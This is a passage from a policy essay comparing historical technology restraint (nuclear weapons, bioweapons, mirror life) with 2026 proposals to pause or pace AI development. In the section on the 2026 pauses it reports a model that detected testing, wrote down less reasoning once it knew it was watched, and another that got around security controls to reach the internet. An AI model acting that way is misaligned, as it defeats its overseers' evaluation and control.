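Weapons are a harder test, because the state that builds them gets the benefit itself. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many others could have built them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

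Several things kept down the number of nuclear-armed states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan with its own arsenal, and pressed others to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Some states went ahead anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

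If nine of the 31 to 38 nuclear programmes in Maas's count produced a lasting arsenal, 71% to 76% did not. That is a far better result than Kennedy feared. But these percentages measure how far the weapon spread, and all of this restraint came after the first bomb was built.

Governments made stronger formal commitments on biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, the decision Joy took as his precedent, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited their development, production and stockpiling. The convention provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the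 programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union, a founding party to the treaty, broke it for about two decades. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the lessons of the three case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls the Soviet programme the best example that comes to mind of a government secretly doing what others would condemn. The United States still kept to its renunciation, but it gave up less than it seemed to, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

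### Pauses called by scientists

Scientists have sometimes acted before governments did. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers could already do the work and many wanted to, but they are generally thought to have respected the request. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment, and the technique later became routine.

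Asilomar is a good precedent for delaying work for a year or so while a small group of experts writes rules under which it will continue. Its organisers never sought permanent restraint, so it is a poor precedent for that.

Scientists tried something closer to a lasting prohibition with heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until its safety was better understood and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

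The norm probably discouraged many capable laboratories, and the punishment gave others a reason not to copy him. But the technique was cheap enough for one small team to use without attracting much notice, and professional disapproval came too late to prevent the births.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the most recent case, and it comes closest to an attempt to stop a technology before anyone has built it. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but natural organisms use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend on the usual forms, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

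In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged in *Science* that nobody create mirror organisms unless there was compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had wanted to build them. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologists Adamala and Glass describe how they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018 and why they now oppose the research.

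The barrier to creating mirror cells is still largely voluntary. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating them, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments in the medium term, as a step towards stronger government action. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist in February 2026, reports that those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now actively pursuing mirror bacteria.

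Meanwhile, the supporting science continues. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had built several of its basic parts, including enzymes. Such molecules have legitimate uses, such as in drugs that last longer in the body. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins.

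Nobody has yet had to hold back from building a mirror organism they were able to build. WHO puts the capability at least a decade away, and Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image systems, doubted in Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* therefore gives the scientists too much credit, for now, in saying they halted progress in their own field. They have changed the aims of the people most likely to build a mirror organism, at a stage when few careers and little money depended on building one.

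The table sorts the main cases by outcome.

| Outcome | Case | What held people back | How long | Who went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | Mirror bacteria | Warning from leading researchers; few benefits | Since December 2024 | Nobody known as of early 2026 |
| Never deployed | Geoengineering | Opposition from scientists and campaigners | From the 1970s to at least March 2023 | No country |
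| Delayed | Recombinant DNA | Voluntary pause, then safety rules | About a year | Nobody known during the pause |
| Delayed | COVID-19 challenge trials | Cautious review boards | Until after the first vaccine approvals | One trial, with permission |
| Built by a few | Nuclear weapons | Treaty, inspections, alliances, pressure | Since 1945, with gradual spread | Nine states have them today |
| Built by a few | Biological weapons | Treaty without inspections; limited military need | Since 1972 | The Soviet Union, secretly |
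| Built by a few | Genome-edited babies | Professional norms and national rules | About three years after the 2015 statement | He Jiankui's team |
| Built by many, refused by some | Nuclear power | Referendums, protest, costly regulation | Decades in Italy | France and many others |

### Was it really restraint?

Sceptics can explain much of this table without restraint, most simply by arguing that the technology would not have worked. That is a fair description of mirror life for now, and cost helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft on Maas's list. Maas replies that observers apply this explanation too freely, even to technologies that states gave up because of risk or moral concern. His reply is convincing for nuclear weapons, since countries with advanced nuclear industries have gone without them for decades, but weaker for projects that never reached a prototype.

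Another explanation is that people had a substitute, so they lost little by giving up the technology. A coastal city worried about rising seas can build levees for about the same price as geoengineering, or less. Drug makers who want mirror-image molecules can probably get enough of them from ordinary chemistry. West Germany had American protection in place of its own nuclear weapons.

This makes the cases weaker evidence of voluntary restraint but more useful to a funder. The American guarantee to West Germany was itself a policy, and it reduced the demand for a German bomb. Anyone trying to prevent a dangerous AI capability can likewise look for a safer way to provide most of what its developers want. This approach fails if the dangerous version remains much better than the substitute.

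Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt his own organisation's cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A technology may be worth trillions of dollars to the world and very little to anyone in a position to build it. He cannot tell whether the real temptation in the three cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For geoengineering, Heninger puts the worldwide benefit in the trillions each year, but the net gain to a large country acting alone at about $10 billion. The two researchers also seem to differ on vaccines. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions in extra profit by launching earlier, whereas Korzekwa doubts it, because demand was not changing quickly enough for two months to matter.

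Korzekwa partly answers this by noting that some of the benefits would have gone to identifiable actors. Cheaper electricity would have saved American buyers tens of billions of dollars a year, and health agencies exist to produce the public benefits that companies can't sell. Nuclear weapons offer a better answer, because a state that builds a bomb keeps the military advantage for itself, yet most of the states that considered building one ended up without it. Value capture is therefore a serious objection to the geoengineering and vaccine cases but a much weaker one to non-proliferation.

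Neither collection can show how often restraint works. AI Impacts finds cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related literature, then picks promising ones, so failures of restraint don't enter the sample. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that AI Impacts has not investigated, including the human genetic engineering and nuclear construction explosives already discussed. Maas, by contrast, worries that his list is too short because some cases are undocumented. The count of nuclear programmes is more informative than either list because it includes the states that succeeded as well as those that gave up.

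### Conditions that made restraint easier

The successful cases have some features in common, though no single case has all of them.

A promise not to build a technology is easier to check when building it requires visible facilities. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and is hard to mistake for anything else. Korzekwa notes that neighbours and regulators would learn fairly early if someone were building a nuclear power plant in the United States. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could hide weapons work inside a civilian organisation.

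A long project with no useful intermediate product is easier to stop, because its backers have to keep paying before they see any return. If every stage is profitable, each stage pays for the next, and there is no natural point to stop. Maas lists the lack of useful intermediate products among the features that helped states hold back on their own, along with strong ownership by a single institution. A Soviet committee could end OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, because no competing Soviet company could take it over.

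Public aversion can be powerful but is hard to direct. Local protesters stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. Accidents then gave opponents examples to cite for decades. But the public reaction need not match the danger. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, and Germany responded to the accident by closing reactors while coal continued to kill far more people. Korzekwa argues that Chernobyl was a strong case for responsible reactor design, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. A funder who hopes that an accident will produce good policy is taking a large risk.

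Influential scientists have most effect early on, when a field is small and officials have few other experts to consult. Their influence works in both directions. Crutzen opened up geoengineering research almost by himself, while the pioneers of mirror cells helped to close their own line of work. Mint lists five conditions behind the restraint on mirror life:

- Researchers in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
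- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No state had made getting there first part of its competitive position.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

According to the article, some scientists might still be pursuing mirror organisms if any of the five conditions had been missing. But one case can't establish that each condition was necessary. Nuclear non-proliferation, for example, had considerable success even though several states had committed a great deal to getting the bomb.

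Restraint can also reinforce itself. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. When countries began building fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which kept reactors expensive and gave electricity companies another reason not to order them. This is one way the yearly chance of adopting a technology can keep falling. The effect depends on technologies improving through use, so it is much weaker when developers can make progress in private with little deployment.

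Maas thinks several of these features are absent or weaker in AI. He presents the history as a source of possible interventions, but does not promise that they will work.

### When one violation is enough

A restraint that holds in most places is very valuable if the harm grows with the number of violators. Someone worried about nuclear waste will probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants removes about half the harm. Korzekwa points out that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, norms and regulation that together were as effective as those that restrained nuclear power would still be inadequate.

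If 30 organisations could each build such a system, and each independently had a 95% chance of never doing so, the chance that none of them would build it is only 21%. If each had a 99% chance, it is 74%. To be 90% sure that nobody builds the system, each organisation would need about a 99.65% chance of never building it. In the non-proliferation record, the share of programmes that ended without a lasting arsenal is far lower, at roughly three-quarters.

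He Jiankui's experiment was enough on its own to break the norm, but its direct risk fell on three children, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm. The WHO thinks that treatments for people would be extremely hard to develop and distribute, and that protecting every affected species and the environment would probably be impossible.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) put prevention first and treat countermeasures as limited contingencies. They recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. This departs from the usual logic of an arms race, but it makes sense if a second mirror organism would not protect its owner from the first.

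A promise by law-abiding laboratories not to build something may also stop people who would ignore such a promise. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist argues that malicious actors could not create mirror organisms unless legitimate organisations had already developed most of the methods. The scientist concludes that legitimate researchers should stop far enough short of the final step that no one else could complete the work. The scientist accepts that this might mean giving up useful research, including work that would look harmless by the standards applied to other hazards.

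## Whether AI development can be stopped or slowed, and for how long

Applying the same principle to AI would require governments to forbid some work well short of superintelligence and then check that nobody was doing it in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has published the most detailed plan for this. Its staff think AI companies are not on course to solve the alignment problem before somebody builds superintelligence.

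### A draft treaty for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would hold back superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The main tool is a limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The rules would be roughly these:

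- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers need approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors monitor those runs. Smaller runs need no approval.
- Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments track newly made AI chips, so that none end up at an unmonitored site.
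- Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable, or on anything that would defeat the monitoring.

Companies had already passed the upper limit when the plan came out. Two models close to the 2025 frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also expect better methods to let developers get much more out of the same compute by the time a treaty takes effect.

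Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so it requires visible facilities, which made some earlier technologies easier to restrain. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would then have physical access to the monitored data centres to check whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones, which the treaty allows. A single hidden group of 16 H100s would be of little use for forbidden training, because even if the chips achieved half their rated speed for low-precision arithmetic, they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

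Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview them regularly. Inspectors would also check that mid-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These checks might still miss a determined government's work, given that the Soviet Union hid a much more physical kind of research for about two decades.

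The plan leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly quit the treaty could therefore start training quickly, because it would already have the hardware. The coalition would then rely on sanctions and, in the extreme, on direct action to disrupt the project. If governments had instead destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

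They also acknowledge that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the technical measures would work if governments adopted them at once. That claim is harder to defend a year later. The treaty controls training but lets people run existing models, which is safe only if none of those models is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say that AI able to automate a substantial part of AI development would make this assumption false. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement doesn't show that the model can do this, but it suggests that existing models are closer to being able to than they were.

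### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, one of the four people behind the treaty, later listed 15 developments that could make it impossible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of hardware | None | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads | Owners learn to evade chip monitoring |
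| Training limits stop working | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models exist | Someone trains one; its weights get out; a model spreads by itself | None | None |
| Politics turns against restraint | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or war between states | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

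Barnett considers four of the developments reversible, and all of them except evasion of chip monitoring are political, even though sceptics usually cite politics as the reason a treaty is hopeless. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. By contrast, nobody can make the world forget a more efficient training method. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them. A refusal that leaders could in principle reverse might also last until one of the irreversible developments happens.

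All three entries about dangerous models fall in the first column, because a trained model is so much easier to hide than the process of training it. Barnett gives three reasons:

- Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the result.
- The trained parameters, or weights, of the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.
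- Developers make many copies during normal training, on many different chips, so they cannot prove to anyone else that they have deleted them all.

Enforcing a treaty that limits training requires monitoring a modest number of very large sites. Containing a finished model is harder because it requires monitoring every small cluster that could run the model, and even then somebody may have copied the weights before monitoring began. For this reason, which also underlies the firebreak for mirror life, Barnett wants governments to stop developers from training any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, help build one that could, or be modified into either.

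Nobody knows where the points of no return are, and governments might recognise one only after passing it. Barnett recommends cheap steps that keep open the option of stopping AI development without stopping it yet. Governments could record where AI chips are, steer small buyers towards renting computers rather than owning them, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places. They could also pay for better chip monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. Much of this would be equally useful to a government that wanted only to slow AI down, since it would also need to know who is training what. It would be much less useful to a government that planned to rely on lawsuits after harm had occurred.

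### How long a compute limit would hold

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year that research continues, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less calculation. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, which is 1,000 times the treaty's upper limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years the capability needs 10^27 ÷ r^t. It comes under the limit when r^t reaches 1,000, so

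t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln r.

The next table also shows when the capability would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers no longer need anyone's approval.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until it falls below 10^24 FLOP | Years until it falls below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The rate of 3 comes from research by Ho and colleagues in 2024, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three similar estimates, ranging from just under 3 to about 4, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

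The rate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute. The weighted average of the results is 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. In the example, that interval means the limit could last from 1.3 to 10 years. The top figures may well be too high, because newer models can owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests or to extra computation when they run.

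The rate of 6 is an intermediate value, consistent with *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, which puts the yearly gain at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI, the research group that published it and tracks AI trends, warns that changing some doubtful statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks this approach would probably fail entirely if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. So the restrictions on research, which look like the most objectionable part of the treaty, determine how long it lasts. If they cut the yearly gain to 1.5 times, the limit in the example holds for 17 years. At 1.2 times, it holds for 38 years.

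The table assumes steady rates, but progress could also jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery under the treaty would use up nearly two years of protection at the slowest rate in the table, perhaps with no warning. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain in efficiency may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithm research that still allowed data work would fail to stop much of that gain.

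If the limit stays fixed while research continues, the yearly chance of development in the earlier arithmetic rises over time. A treaty like this one can plausibly delay superintelligence for years or decades. To prevent it forever, governments would have to keep almost all relevant research stopped, and Scher and colleagues don't claim that governments could do this.

### What people were proposing in late 2026

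In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but left open when anyone should use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

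In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He asks companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, then asks democratic countries to coordinate on pace, and finally proposes coordination with authoritarian states.

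In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a law that would, among other things, bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The aim is to keep people involved in each round of AI development.

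In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi objects that the point about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that excludes them. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. He also says Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. These are fair objections. Whether a pause is possible is a separate question from whether it is desirable, and a country could work to make a joint pause possible before deciding whether to use it.

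OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests.

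Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's plan does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Without those details, the proposal is a statement of principle that cannot yet restrain anyone.

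Others think such pacing is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about time, because he expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November, and warned that AI systems could take over within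 6 to 12 months.

A pause could be technically simple. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use all their computing to serve customers and none for training. The group treats this as a stopgap, because companies could still prepare data for later and their engineers would find more efficient ways of running models. The group would then let training resume under looser rules, such as reserving 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.

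The most restrictive proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violators could face 20 years in prison. The newspaper described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

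The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary whose definition also covers systems that match human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition would apply at a much earlier stage of AI development.

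President Donald Trump has taken the opposite position. He told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "It" referred to superintelligence, though he seemed to be using that word for AI in general. His administration has preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June order that lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could help a later agreement but doesn't restrain anyone now.

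| Proposal | What it restricts | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | When researchers can build superintelligence safely |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | A new US department | The ban never ends; the pause ends when rules are in place |
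| AI Futures Project | All frontier development, then its speed | The US government, then an international body | When developers know how to proceed safely, or if China insists on racing |
| Amodei | Use of new models in AI research, plus unsafe training and releases | US law and a qualified agency | After 60 to 90 days for each model, unless the agency extends it |
| OpenAI | Models beyond a series of capability thresholds | Shared standards, with no enforcer named | Limits rise as safeguards improve |

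Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, and their colleagues are less certain than any of these groups. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they doubt whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They recommend preparing now and slowing down only if AI research automation crosses an agreed danger threshold. Even then, they would mainly have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

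### What the 2026 pauses gained

In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable, but the extra time did not settle whether the model was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

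OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Business Standard reports that an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. By 17 November it had released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also began a trial rule requiring a 14-day wait before anyone can use a new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable models. According to Business Standard, Amodei called the postponement proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

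The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures gain. Lifland reports that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company starts training with better methods and recovers most of the lost time. By contrast, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions could be right, because six weeks is a large commercial sacrifice for Anthropic but barely changes when the world gets a dangerous capability.

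A waiting period gains more time because it slows every round in which AI helps build better AI. The estimates cover two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
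| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures depend on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei proposes it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures depend on the rule lasting through the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Each figure is also the median of a wide range of outcomes.

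Even on these assumptions, a 60 to 90 day wait gives much less than the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The agency would have to make the wait much longer, or the other parts of his plan would have to supply most of the time. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. It notes that a waiting period has its largest effect if AI-driven progress is very fast, and has little downside if that progress never comes, so people who disagree about the forecast might still agree on the rule.

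Limiting computing power is another way to slow AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes humans. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would then double every eight. But the model assumes that software improvements alone can't lead to runaway progress. If AI systems could rapidly improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, limits on new computing power would delay AI much less.

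### Would rivals simply catch up?

A company that pauses alone mostly gives its competitors time. Rodriguez argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic was preparing to wait. When the first dangerous system appears depends on the fastest developer, so one company's pause matters only if others join or if it was clearly ahead.

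The same worry applies to countries, but the evidence suggests that the United States could slow down alone for a time without being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would take about a year to close it if the United States halted. Its estimate is longer than the lead because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American research, and they would lose that help if American progress stopped.

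ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. It puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. It concludes that with limits on computing, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. These estimates depend on judgement about how much Chinese companies borrow from American ones, which nobody can observe directly.

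The AI Futures Project says that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so if they race to build a stronger model, China may steal it almost immediately. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

None of this makes a unilateral pause last very long. The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic pacing can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese pause would hold for only perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Concentrating on American law therefore makes sense if a year of extra safety work would be enough, but gaining the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary requires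 work on verification and diplomacy.

### What a halt would cost

Amodei also objects that a pause would delay the benefits of AI. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities, and nobody can predict which treatments it would delay.

Supporters of a halt reply that people would lose less than they imagine. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth, given enough data centres. The article is less optimistic about the politics, and compares the AI Futures plan for US–China cooperation to a fairy tale. Scher and colleagues would also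 allow new specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

This reply works well for a short pause but less well for a halt of several decades, during which people would fall further and further behind what they could have had. Scher and colleagues, though, weigh the loss from a long halt against a chance of human extinction that they put at 10% or more.

A halt would also give governments new powers to inspect data centres and question researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse them. Scher and colleagues answer that building superintelligence without a treaty could concentrate far more power in the hands of a few company leaders. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. For anyone who doubts that, a halt would guarantee surveillance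 in order to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

A halt would also be more disruptive if it started later. Governments could leave ordinary users alone and concentrate on large training runs if the halt began before anyone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, but after that they would also have to control how people run AI. Barnett warns that if governments could not trust their monitoring methods, they might have to switch off AI chips, which would end even the benefits people already get from AI.

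## What mitigation can do, and where it may fail

Slowing AI development only gains time, which somebody has to use to reduce the harm that dangerous capabilities could do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish two ways of reducing it. Capability modification changes which AI systems exist, how they behave or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. Adaptation takes all of that as given and changes the rest of society so that the same systems do less damage, as when an electricity company repairs its control software.

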